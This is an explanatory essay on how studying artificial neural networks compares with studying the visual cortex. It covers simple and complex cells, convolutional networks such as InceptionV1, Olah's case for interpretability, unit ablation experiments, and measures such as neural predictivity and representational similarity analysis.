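# Studying artificial neural networks to understand intelligence, and how their features compare with biological vision

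## Visual neurons, artificial neurons and how each is studied

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple, connected elements. Its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections, which a training procedure sets, not a programmer. The whole network is stored in a computer's memory, so a researcher can read every connection, record every element at once, change one of them and run the same input again. Nobody can do this with a living brain. Some researchers conclude that examining the parts of networks could show how intelligence works in general, whether in computers or in living things.

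Vision is a good area for testing that idea. Physiologists have recorded from single cells in cats' visual systems since the 1950s, and networks trained to recognise photographs develop detectors that resemble some of those cells.

### From the eye to the temporal lobe

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, sends signals to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. The nucleus passes them to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Signals used for object recognition then travel through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. Signals also travel backwards along this route, so this one-way description is most accurate for the first moments after an image appears.

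The patterns that make a cell fire change along the visual pathway. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (2016) gives the usual outline, in which cells in V1 respond to edges, cells in V4 to curved contours, and cells in IT to faces and other objects that matter to the animal. Cells also become more tolerant of changes in the image, so an IT cell keeps responding when its object moves or changes size, while a V1 cell may stop responding after a small shift. How the cortex builds the later responses from the earlier ones is much less clear, partly because a single V4 neuron may receive input from a substantial fraction of the surface of V1.

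Each of these cells has a receptive field, the part of the visual scene that can change its response. In the retina and the geniculate nucleus, the fields are round. Light in the middle excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the reverse. For some time nobody knew what cortical fields looked like. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been listening to one cortical cell over a loudspeaker for hours in 1958, without success, when they slid a black dot into their apparatus and the cell fired "like a machine gun". Their later work led to a Nobel Prize in 1981.

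Hubel and Wiesel (1962) gave the full account in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They inserted tungsten electrodes into the cortex of forty anaesthetised cats, projected patterns of light onto a screen, and classified 303 cortical cells by their responses. They called 233 of them simple. A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side. The effects of light on the two kinds of strip cancel out, so lighting the whole field produces almost no response. The best stimulus for many of these cells is a narrow slit of light that just covers an excitatory strip. Rotating the slit by more than about five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

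Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. One of these did not respond to round spots of any size, but it did respond to a horizontal slit, almost regardless of the slit's exact position within a field three degrees across. Complex cells, then, are selective for orientation and much less so for position. The counts of simple and complex cells are approximate, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and thought that longer study might have shown some of them to be complex.

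They also proposed how these cells might be wired. In their scheme, a simple cell receives input from several geniculate cells whose round fields lie in a row, so it responds to a line. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same orientation but slightly different positions, so it responds to a line of that orientation wherever it falls. They called the scheme tentative and had no way to check it. Ideally, they wrote, one would examine the receptive fields of all of a cortical cell's inputs one by one, but the techniques of the day seemed "hopelessly inadequate" for that.

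Later researchers put the simple cell's striped field into a formula, the Gabor filter: a small patch of stripes that fades at its edges. In its plainest form it is

$$G(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi x/\lambda+\varphi)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, $\lambda$ the width of the stripes, and $\varphi$ where in the patch the bright stripes fall. Rotating the axes gives the other orientations. To predict a simple cell's response, one multiplies the image by the filter point by point, adds everything up and treats a negative total as silence. The standard model of a complex cell, known as the energy model, takes two such filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares both totals and adds them. As a striped pattern slides across the field, one total follows a cosine and the other a sine, and since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$ the sum stays level.

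Gabor filters are a good first description of many V1 cells, but they describe many others poorly. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from the upper layer of V1 in two awake macaques. An earlier analysis had found that a large proportion of neurons there were highly selective for corners, curves, crosses and similar patterns. Models that started from more intricate filters predicted the responses of those neurons considerably better than models that started from Gabor filters. Reports that a network has "V1-like" filters therefore usually compare it with a textbook description of V1 that leaves out neurons like these.

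### Units, weights and convolution

A unit is the network's much simplified counterpart of a neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and passes on the result. In most vision networks, it changes a negative result to zero before passing it on. A layer is a set of units that take their inputs from the same place, and in a deep network each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs.

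Take a unit with nine weights arranged in a square (a 3 by 3 filter) and no offset, looking at a patch of nine pixels that is dark except for its right-hand column:

```
filter          patch
-1   0   1      0   0   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1
```

Each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the unit's output is 3. On a uniform patch, with every pixel at 1, each row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the output is 0. A patch whose top row is 1 and the rest 0 also gives 0. The unit therefore responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the right, but not to a horizontal edge or uniform light. It behaves roughly like a simple cell with one inhibitory and one excitatory strip.

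Setting the bottom row of weights to zero reduces the output for the first patch from 3 to 2, which shows that the row supplied a third of the response. Silencing a part to see what changes is called ablation. The same ablation leaves the output for the uniform patch at 0, so someone who tested only uniform patches would conclude that the bottom row has no function.

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of outputs called a feature map. If the filter detects a certain kind of edge, the map records where that edge occurs. Researchers generally treat all copies of a filter as one unit, since they differ only in position. A layer holds dozens or hundreds of different filters, and each filter in the next layer takes all of their maps as input, so it can respond to combinations such as two edges that meet in a corner. Between some layers,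 the network also pools each map, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. An edge can then move by a pixel or two without changing the output much, which is roughly how a complex cell behaves.

The weights in the example were set by hand, but a working network gets its weights from training. They start out more or less random. The network receives a photograph and produces a guess, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have made the guess less wrong. All the weights then move a little in the right direction, and the cycle repeats over many photographs. The procedure doesn't specify that units should detect edges, curves or eyes; if such units appear, it is because they improved the guesses. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the first major demonstration to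 1989, when a small convolutional network learned to read handwritten digits. The method became popular in 2012, when an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories.

### InceptionV1

Much of the detailed research on how vision networks work internally has used one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and won that year's ImageNet contest, for which they had built it. It has 22 layers with weights. The first applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and most of the later ones belong to modules that run filters of several sizes in parallel and stack the resulting maps. Researchers still use the modules' names, such as 3a and 3b, to identify locations in the network. The listed layer sizes add up to about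 6.8 million adjustable numbers, all set by training on some 1.2 million labelled photographs.

The winning entry's top five guesses did not include the correct category for 6.67 per cent of the test images. The entry combined the predictions of seven networks, using 144 crops of each image. A single network using one crop per image, which is closer to what a researcher analyses, had an error rate of 10.07 per cent.

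InceptionV1 became a standard network to study largely through the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. In 2020, as part of that series, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted all the units in the first five layers into groups. According to their overview, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, these layers progress from raw pixels to boundaries, then to curves, circles and spirals, and then to detectors for eyes and crude detectors for very small heads. Better classifiers have existed for years, but researchers still study InceptionV1 because so much of it is already labelled. Gorton (2024) studied the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, a newer technique for separating features that share units.

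### The same experiments in a network and in an animal

The first step in studying either kind of neuron is to record its activity. In an artificial network, researchers can read every unit's activation for every image, without noise. Recording from an animal requires an instrument, and each instrument has limitations. A microelectrode picks up the electrical impulses of one cell or a few cells near its tip, with very fine timing. Hubel and Wiesel recorded about eight cells per cat this way. To find out afterwards where those cells had been, they burned small marks along the electrode's track and sliced the brain. Calcium imaging records many more cells. The cells carry a protein that glows when calcium enters them, as it does when they fire, and a microscope films the glow. The recordings that Wu and colleagues used cover 1,142 neurons in one monkey and 979 in the other. The signal is slower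 and less direct than an electrode's, and it comes only from whatever layer the microscope can see.

After recording a neuron's responses, researchers most often plot a tuning curve, which shows how the response varies with one property of the stimulus. For orientation, they show bars at many angles (48 in the macaque experiment, 7.5 degrees apart) and look for the peak. The same procedure works for an artificial network, and it has the same weakness: the experimenter must guess in advance which property to vary. Hubel and Wiesel found the best stimuli for complex cells by trial and error, and warned that this could make a cell seem more or less complicated than it was. The problem remained six decades later. Wu and colleagues had responses to as many as 9,500 patterns but still excluded about a third of their neurons, mostly because none of the patterns produced much response.

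In an artificial network, researchers can find an image that strongly activates a unit without guessing. Feature visualization starts from random noise and uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel should change to raise the unit's output. After many small adjustments, the noise becomes an image that activates the unit very strongly, such as a curve at a particular angle. This image shows an extreme case, so the unit's response to ordinary photographs has to be checked separately. Researchers can't calculate these pixel changes directly from a brain. The closest equivalent, which Lindsay describes, is to fit a network to a neuron's recorded responses (later work calls this a digital twin), compute the image that most activates the fitted model, and show that image to the animal. Images made this way made real neurons fire above their normal rates.

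Recording and visualization show what a cell's activity correlates with, but finding out what the activity is for requires interfering with it. In an artificial network, ablation takes one line of code, affects only the intended weights, and can be fully reversed by restoring them. The older method for studying brains uses lesions. Surgeons destroy a piece of tissue, or physicians study patients who have lost tissue to a stroke, and they observe what the subject can no longer do. A lesion removes everything in its area, the loss is generally permanent, and the rest of the brain begins to adapt. Optogenetics is far more precise. Researchers give chosen types of cell a gene for a light-sensitive protein, and can then use light to switch those cells on or off reversibly within milliseconds. However, the method normally acts on a whole population of cells that share a marker, and the light has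 to reach them.

The strengths of an artificial network's connections, called weights, are stored in a file. The closest biological equivalent is a connectome, a map of the cells in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them. Anatomists usually trace these connections through thousands of electron-microscope images of very thin slices of the tissue, which is dead by then. The map shows which cells connect to which, but it doesn't directly show how strongly each connection acts.

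### How much of the likeness engineers put there

The convolutional network descends from a model of the brain. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) thought that conventional physiology alone would almost certainly not reveal how brains recognise patterns, and that a machine with the same ability would give "a powerful clue". This is an early form of the argument for studying artificial networks today. His network follows Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, alternating layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. All the S-cells in a group apply the same weights at different positions, and a C-cell responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its area does. The initial weights already gave the S-cells a faint preference for particular orientations.

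Fukushima knew that his scheme was biologically doubtful. Some geniculate fibres connect directly to complex cells, which contradicts the original hierarchy, and he conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses repeat the same pattern from place to place, as they did in his model. Modern networks still inherited the architecture, with filters repeated across the image, pooling, and successive stages with larger and larger receptive fields.

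Lindsay concludes that only similarities nobody built into a network can count as evidence that it sees as brains do. By that standard, the larger receptive fields of units in later layers and the tolerance of small shifts that pooling gives them count for little, because both are built in. Szegedy and colleagues contrast their network, InceptionV1, whose filters were all learned in training, with an earlier model of primate cortex that used hand-designed Gabor filters. Lindsay reports that Gabor-like filters also appear in the first layer of trained networks. This similarity does count as evidence, because nobody put it there, but it would be weak evidence of kinship with brains in particular if almost any learning system arrived at such filters.

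The question is therefore whether artificial networks are easier to understand than brains, given that every experiment above costs less and gives cleaner results in a network, and whether understanding them would teach us about anything other than artificial networks.

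## The case that artificial networks are easier to reverse engineer than brains

Chris Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until the end of 2020 and then helped found the AI company Anthropic. His short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six advantages he has over a neuroscientist. He says he knows little about neuroscience, and he concludes only that anyone hoping to understand networks quickly should use all six advantages, since brilliant people have studied the brain for decades and are still just beginning to understand it. In an interview the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he made the larger claim that networks could teach us things we don't know.

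### Recording and wiring

A physiologist can record only some of an animal's cells, has limited control over which ones, and can show the animal only so many images. Olah writes that researchers studying artificial networks often work with the responses of every unit to millions of photographs. An artificial network's connections don't weaken with repeated use, and a researcher who forgot to test something can go back to the same, unchanged units.

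The second advantage he lists is access to the wiring. Unlike a connectome, a network's file records whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strongly. Researchers also know the exact rule by which each unit combines its inputs. In principle, this is all they need to work out what the network does.

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the units at both ends respond to. Olah told 80,000 Hours that papers often show a network's first-layer weights, because those connect to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, but almost never show weights from later layers. He compares units to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which nobody can follow without knowing what the variables stand for.

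Once the units have labels, some of the weights can be read as a procedure. Olah's example is how InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. At every stage, each pathway inhibits the other, since a head can't face both ways. At the end, a single unit takes input from both and responds to a head facing either direction. Olah's group has also rewritten one circuit, which detects curves, by hand.

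### A thousand units against 150 million neurons

The third advantage comes from convolution. InceptionV1's first layer applies each filter at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, so a researcher who understands one filter understands 12,544 elements of the network. Olah says this weight sharing often cuts the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. He compares the roughly 150 million neurons in human V1 with the roughly 1,000 units in InceptionV1's early layers, generously defined, which are few enough for people to study one at a time.

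The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage. It counts a filter once, however many positions it covers, but counts every V1 neuron separately, although V1 also has many cells that prefer the same orientation at different places. Counting V1 neurons by type would give a much smaller number. Nobody can say how much smaller, because similar cells in a brain aren't guaranteed to have the same connections. In a convolutional network, the copies of a filter are identical by design, so checking one is enough.

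Some units are also rotated copies of one another, and their connections are rotated to match. Olah said in the interview that treating these copies as a single unit made the curve circuit 50 times simpler.

### Causal tests with optimized images

A unit that responds to photographs of dogs' heads may be detecting the whole head, only an ear, an eye or a certain parting in the fur, or something that merely tends to appear in pictures of dogs. The researcher may not have thought of the right candidate. Feature visualization, the fourth advantage Olah lists, helps with both problems. It starts with an image of noise and changes it to make the unit respond more strongly, so whatever appears in the image is there because it strengthened the response. If the unit had been detecting a watermark, a watermark would appear. Olah cautions that the result also depends on regularization, the extra constraints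 that researchers impose to keep the images legible. Some neuroscientists optimize images through a network fitted to a biological neuron, but Olah doubts that this proves causation in the same way.

Feature visualization doesn't work on every network, though. Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried it on a convolutional network they had trained to play a simple video game. Beyond the first layer, it produced only featureless clouds of colour. Changing the constraints, the objective and the game's graphics didn't help. They suspect that the game requires so little vision that the network can rely on small configurations of pixels, and that these shortcuts behave unpredictably on the unusual images produced during optimization. They then looked instead at game frames that strongly activated particular combinations of units. These frames revealed features such as coins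 and platforms, but they have the same problem as the dog's ear example, because a frame contains many things besides the one that caused the response.

### Erasing objects and blinding a player

The fifth advantage is that network researchers can silence or activate any single unit and change a single weight, which goes beyond what optogenetics allows. Olah illustrates this with the rewritten curve circuit and two other experiments.

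Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, worked on image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. A generator of this kind learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real photographs. For each kind of object, the researchers looked for a set of units in one layer with a large average causal effect:

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{on}})]-\mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{off}})]$$

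Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is the picture with the units forced to a high value and $x_{\text{off}}$ the picture with them forced to zero. The function $s$ is 1 wherever a separate labelling network finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many pictures and positions.

In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of the layer's 512 units erased most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Tables and chairs shrank and thinned out but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned which objects a type of room always contains. In pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the generator filled in the parts of the buildings that the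 trees had hidden.

Bau and colleagues also forced units on. Activating 20 door units on a church wall produced a door whose size, material and style suited the building, but activating them in the sky or on a tree produced no door. Something in the later layers suppressed it, and they could not explain how, even though they had every weight. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes the general problem that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes.

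In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, although nobody had labelled those objects in training. The intact network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing those four units lowered accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed. When the researchers instead kept those 20 units and removed the layer's other 492, the network still scored 77.7 per cent on ski resorts. A lesion can show that part of a brain is necessary for a task, but researchers cannot remove 96 per cent of a brain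 area and test what is left.

Olah also cites Hilton and colleagues' network that plays the game CoinRun. An agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin, avoiding circular saws and moving enemies. The researchers identified the features in the network's third layer that responded to each hazard. They then edited the weights by hand to make one version blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels each version failed, by cause.

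| Cause of failure | Original | Saw-blind | Blind to left-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The edits had their intended effects, though deaths from enemies moving right also rose in the third version, probably because enemies can turn round. But the agent edited to be blind to saws could still partly detect them. It failed 12.76 per cent of levels because of saws, compared with 32.20 per cent for the original agent when the researchers made saws invisible in the game. Further editing removed at most about half of the agent's ability to detect saws before its other skills suffered. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws, which the researchers had not found. They could discover this because they knew exactly what they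 had changed and could repeat the test on thousands of new levels.

### One specimen for everybody

The sixth advantage, which may do the most to help researchers build on earlier work, is that everyone who studies InceptionV1 has the same network. Neuroscientists can't share neurons this way, because every brain has different ones. Even the discoverer of an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because probes have to come out, animals die and cells change. In InceptionV1, unit 447 in module 4c, which Olah's group knows as a car detector, is a car detector in every copy. OpenAI put up a website, Microscope, where anyone could look up a unit and see what activates it. Olah describes the result as thousands of "footholds", units that people understand fairly well and whose connections they know, so that each new study can start from the last one.

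He also sees a moral advantage in studying networks instead of animals. He cares a great deal about animals, and although he accepts that research can justify some suffering, he is glad not to weigh an experiment's value against the suffering it causes each time. He also thinks people should ask whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration. If they did, this advantage would shrink.

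### From one network to methods nobody had

Olah thinks neural networks contain something worth finding because people can train them to classify photographs and translate text well, yet nobody knows how to write a program directly that does either. He told 80,000 Hours that if an alien organism with such abilities landed on Earth, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it.

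The argument is that a trained network's weights and architecture entirely determine its behavior, so together they amount to a working method for the task it performs. No engineer wrote this method, so nobody needs to have known it beforehand. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared training with ordinary programming, where people write source code and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Training goes straight from a goal to the machine instructions, without any source code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes such systems as grown more than built. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that Olah helped to start, is the attempt to write the missing source code afterwards.

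Some features of artificial networks surprised Olah. Vision networks contain units that respond when fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. He had never heard anyone predict these units. In CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, about 5 per cent of the last layer concerned geography, which he says he would never have guessed. He hopes for what he calls a "microscope AI", a network that people study to understand the world better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises the same possibility. It suggests that networks trained on games such as chess may reach solutions their developers could not foresee, and that people could learn from them.

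The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people can learn a method because the weights contain it. The method might consist of millions of small adjustments with no shorter description, in which case the weights would already be the best account of it. A method found in one network may also be a quirk of that network, so a claim about intelligence in general needs evidence that other systems arrive at the same method. As for simple laws, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

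### The six advantages in large language models

Olah drew his list of advantages mainly from convolutional vision networks. Most attention in 2025 and 2026 has gone to large language models, which are vastly bigger and use a different design, the transformer. How many of the advantages carry over depends first on who has the weights. A company that keeps them secret usually lets outsiders only send text in and read text out. Barez and colleagues note that this often rules out both reading a model's activity and intervening on it. Outsiders then lose nearly all the advantages and have less access to the model than a physiologist has to a mouse, though the company's own staff keep every advantage. When the weights are published, anyone can download them, so researchers can still study identical copies of the same network.

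Large networks are hard to understand even for people with full access to them. In 2021, Olah thought the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. Olah was still optimistic. He hoped that repeated patterns would simplify the work, that researchers would find larger structures comparable to tissues in a body, and that society might pay a thousand people to audit an important model.

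He also expected features to become clearer as models improved, and he cited Hilton's experiments as the most rigorous evidence. The researchers judged an average of 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, and about 84 per cent in those trained on 100,000 levels. The two judges could partly guess which agent they were looking at, and Hilton and colleagues call the result illustrative.

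Automating interpretability was not one of Olah's favourite approaches, partly because he likes the idea of humans doing the understanding, but researchers have adopted it anyway. According to Barez and colleagues, manual inspection is impractical at current model sizes, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features, and language models to describe them. Olah proposed studying each of the thousand units in InceptionV1 individually, but nobody can do that with today's large models.

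Transformers don't use convolution, but they also apply the same weights at every position in a text, so researchers don't have to study one unit for the tenth word and another for the eleventh. Their wiring is harder to read, though. A layer in InceptionV1 mostly passes its results to the next one, while every layer in a transformer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, so a unit can directly affect any later layer. Components called attention heads also move information between words, and which words they draw on depends on the text, so part of the effective wiring changes with each input. Olah added in 2023 that transformers show far more superposition than vision networks do, and that until researchers can undo it they won't really know what the weights are doing.

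Feature visualization is the hardest method to apply to language models. An optimizer can change a pixel's brightness in small steps, but not a word, because words come from a fixed list. Researchers mostly collect passages that activate a feature instead, and then test their interpretation by switching the feature on or off.

The argument that artificial networks are easier to edit has held up well. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) describes an early experiment that found units in a language model tied to particular facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. Changing those units' activity partly suppressed or amplified the fact, and changing weights could replace it, for example by substituting London for Paris. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behavior this way is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. *Understanding Large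 Language Models* (2026) still finds that explanations typically cover a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or units.

The same review notes that many of the methods resemble those of brain imaging. A linear probe, for instance, is a simple classifier used to detect some property of the input from a layer's activity. It is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists already used on brain scans. Researchers therefore often use a technique suited to limited access even when they have complete access to a model.

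### The reply that brains are easier

*The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* also contains the best-developed argument that brains are easier to reverse engineer. In its thought experiment, aliens have delivered a set of AI agents of unknown design. Each agent is unique, and nobody can copy or pause it. Researchers have only 1960s technology and may insert at most ten electrodes into each agent, all much larger than the circuits they touch. Neuroscientists working under similar limits made more progress than most readers would expect. James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1953 that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed its behavior. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and the technique has worked in every vertebrate tested so far.

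One suggestion is that sparse wiring makes brains tractable. A unit in a typical deep network can gather a feature from pieces scattered over the whole previous layer, but a neuron connects to a much smaller fraction of the brain, so it helps if one cell carries the feature. Widespread activity also uses energy, which favours keeping a computation in one place. Brains also share a similar layout. The substantia nigra, a small structure in the midbrain, has much the same position and job from person to person and even in other species, because genes lay down most of the long-range wiring before birth. A neuroscientist who loses a neuron can still find the same region in the next animal, but when engineers retrain a network from a new random start, a given feature can turn up in any unit of a layer.

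The essay concedes that neuroscience has had far more people and time, and that some of its results look better than they are. Stable wiring is also weaker evidence than it seems. Artificial networks usually have fixed wiring too and learn only by changing connection strengths, yet the same architecture can learn very different tasks.

Whether artificial networks are easier to reverse engineer than brains depends largely on what "easier" means. The essay counts a system as more interpretable if people can more easily describe its algorithms or alter its internal states with predictable and useful results. Olds and Milner altered internal states this way. They found where to put an electrode without learning how the cells there compute a reward. The account of InceptionV1's dog detector describes an algorithm, and a similar account for a rat would require knowing the strengths of the connections.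 On present evidence, brains are easier to map by region, while networks, at least small ones, are easier to explain connection by connection.

Evolution did not select brains for being easy to interpret, so engineers who design networks with that goal should be able to do better. One of the essay's proposals is to add a term to the training procedure that rewards sparse connections. Barez and colleagues now list weight-sparse training among the field's established approaches.

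## The case that networks trained on visual tasks are models of the visual brain

Many neuroscientists, including Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, treat a whole artificial network as a hypothesis about the visual cortex, without taking the network apart. They take a network trained to recognise objects, show the same images to the network and to an animal or a person, and compare the responses. The training uses no brain data. If the network's layers still respond much as areas of the cortex do, the demands of recognising objects may explain why those areas respond as they do.

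A perfect model of IT would have to recognise objects well, because IT does. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) argued the converse, that among networks built roughly like the visual cortex, those that recognise objects well will also tend to respond like IT, even if nobody selected them for that similarity.

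### Predicting a neuron's responses

Yamins and colleagues tested this in two awake macaques, using electrode arrays to record from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys saw 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second. Every image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats, chairs or faces, against an unrelated background. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose, which makes recognition hard for a machine but not for a person.

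The measure they used, neural predictivity, takes four steps:

1. Record each site's response to every image, with repeats to see how much the response varies.
2. Run the same images through the network and take the outputs of one layer. On some of the images, fit a weighted sum of those outputs to the site's responses: $\hat r(x)=b+\sum_i w_i a_i(x)$, where $a_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for image $x$. The fit sets only $b$ and the weights $w_i$ and leaves the network alone.
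3. Use the sum to predict the site's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Correct for noise. A neuron never responds in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1.

Suppose a model's predictions correlate with a neuron's recorded responses at 0.50, and the neuron is so variable that no model could do better than 0.80. The corrected correlation is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Squaring it gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, about 39 per cent. Without the correction, the model accounts for 25 per cent of the total variance. Papers can therefore report the same result as 0.625, 39 per cent or 25 per cent. Yamins and colleagues report the corrected share of variance, and take the median over all the sites in an area.

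They compared almost 6,000 small networks. About a third were random draws from a large space of possible designs, a third came from a search for good object recognition, and a third from a search for good prediction of IT. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those from the recognition search. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as the networks chosen for predicting it. The searches adjusted the networks' design, including the ranges from which the filters' weights were drawn at random, rather than adjusting weights one by one as backpropagation does.

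The researchers then built a larger network of four layers, choosing its design by how well it recognised a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7 per cent in V4, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best alternative model.

Because many IT cells respond to object categories, Yamins and colleagues tested how well category alone predicts neural responses, using a hypothetical model that had every object's correct label. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. The network's fit to V4 is more impressive than its fit to IT, both because category explains so little of V4 and because the search rewarded only the network's final output, so nothing directly pushed the layer below to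 match V4. The network still left about half of the explainable variance in both areas unexplained.

Other researchers have since confirmed the general order, in which earlier layers predict V4 best and later layers predict IT best. This order doesn't follow from the architecture alone. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V4 usually matched a later layer than V1 in trained networks, but both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network of the same design. The order also doesn't prove that the brain needs such a hierarchy. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on human brain activity, and those networks could predict the early visual areas without arranging the areas in a hierarchy.

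### Comparing similarities instead

Fitting a weighted sum takes a lot of data when a model has millions of units. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, had brain responses to only 96 images, so they used representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitting. For each pair of images $j$ and $k$, it measures how different the two patterns of response are:

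$$D_{jk}=1-\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf r_j,\mathbf r_k)$$

Here $\mathbf r_j$ is the list of all the responses to image $j$. With 96 images there are 4,560 pairs. A second table holds the distances calculated the same way for a layer of the network, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. If IT responds similarly to a woman's face and a dog's face but differently to a chair, a good model should do so too. The method doesn't require matching individual units to neurons or having the same number of each.

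Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 model representations with brain scans of people and with existing recordings from single cells in two monkeys. Most of the models came from older computer vision or from neuroscience, and had little or no training with labelled images. None of these correlated with human IT at more than 0.17, even when they were all combined. IT in both species groups human faces with animal faces and separates living things from everything else, but these models did neither. AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, did better. Its correlation with human IT rose from 0.03 in the first layer to 0.24 in the seventh. Because of noise in the scans, a perfect model would have scored between 0.26 and 0.48. AlexNet's correlation with monkey IT reached 0.29, but two animals were too few to estimate what a perfect model would have scored.

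These are correlations between tables of distances, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages from Yamins and colleagues. The study also had no separate result for V4. In one region, the parahippocampal place area, none of AlexNet's layers had a significant correlation with the scans.

The study is sometimes remembered for a stronger result, which the researchers got by adding three classifiers (for living things, faces and bodies) and weighting the layers to fit the human data. The correlation then rose to 0.38, inside the range for a perfect model. They tested the weighted model on images left out of the weighting, so the result wasn't simply overfitting. But because the weights came from brain data, it is weaker evidence that the task alone produces a representation like IT's. The range is also so wide that falling inside it is a modest standard.

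Their title's claim about unsupervised models hasn't lasted. Newer networks learn from images without labels, and *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) reports that they match neural responses at least as well as networks trained with labels. That removed a problem with the original hypothesis, which relied on labelled training even though monkeys learn to see without labels.

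### What each measure can miss

Neural predictivity is a lenient test because the fitted sum can use any of the network's units, so a feature that is weak in the network can still account for most of the prediction. Doerig and colleagues point out that one broadly similar unit might predict thousands of neurons, and that features from an early layer might predict a late area. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that very different networks all predict IT well once the fit can reweight their features, which makes it hard to say which network is the better hypothesis.

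Similarity analysis is stricter than a linear fit, but its score depends partly on differences that don't affect the network's answers. Multiplying one unit's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves those answers exactly the same, but it changes the distances between images and therefore the score. A linear fit can undo this rescaling.

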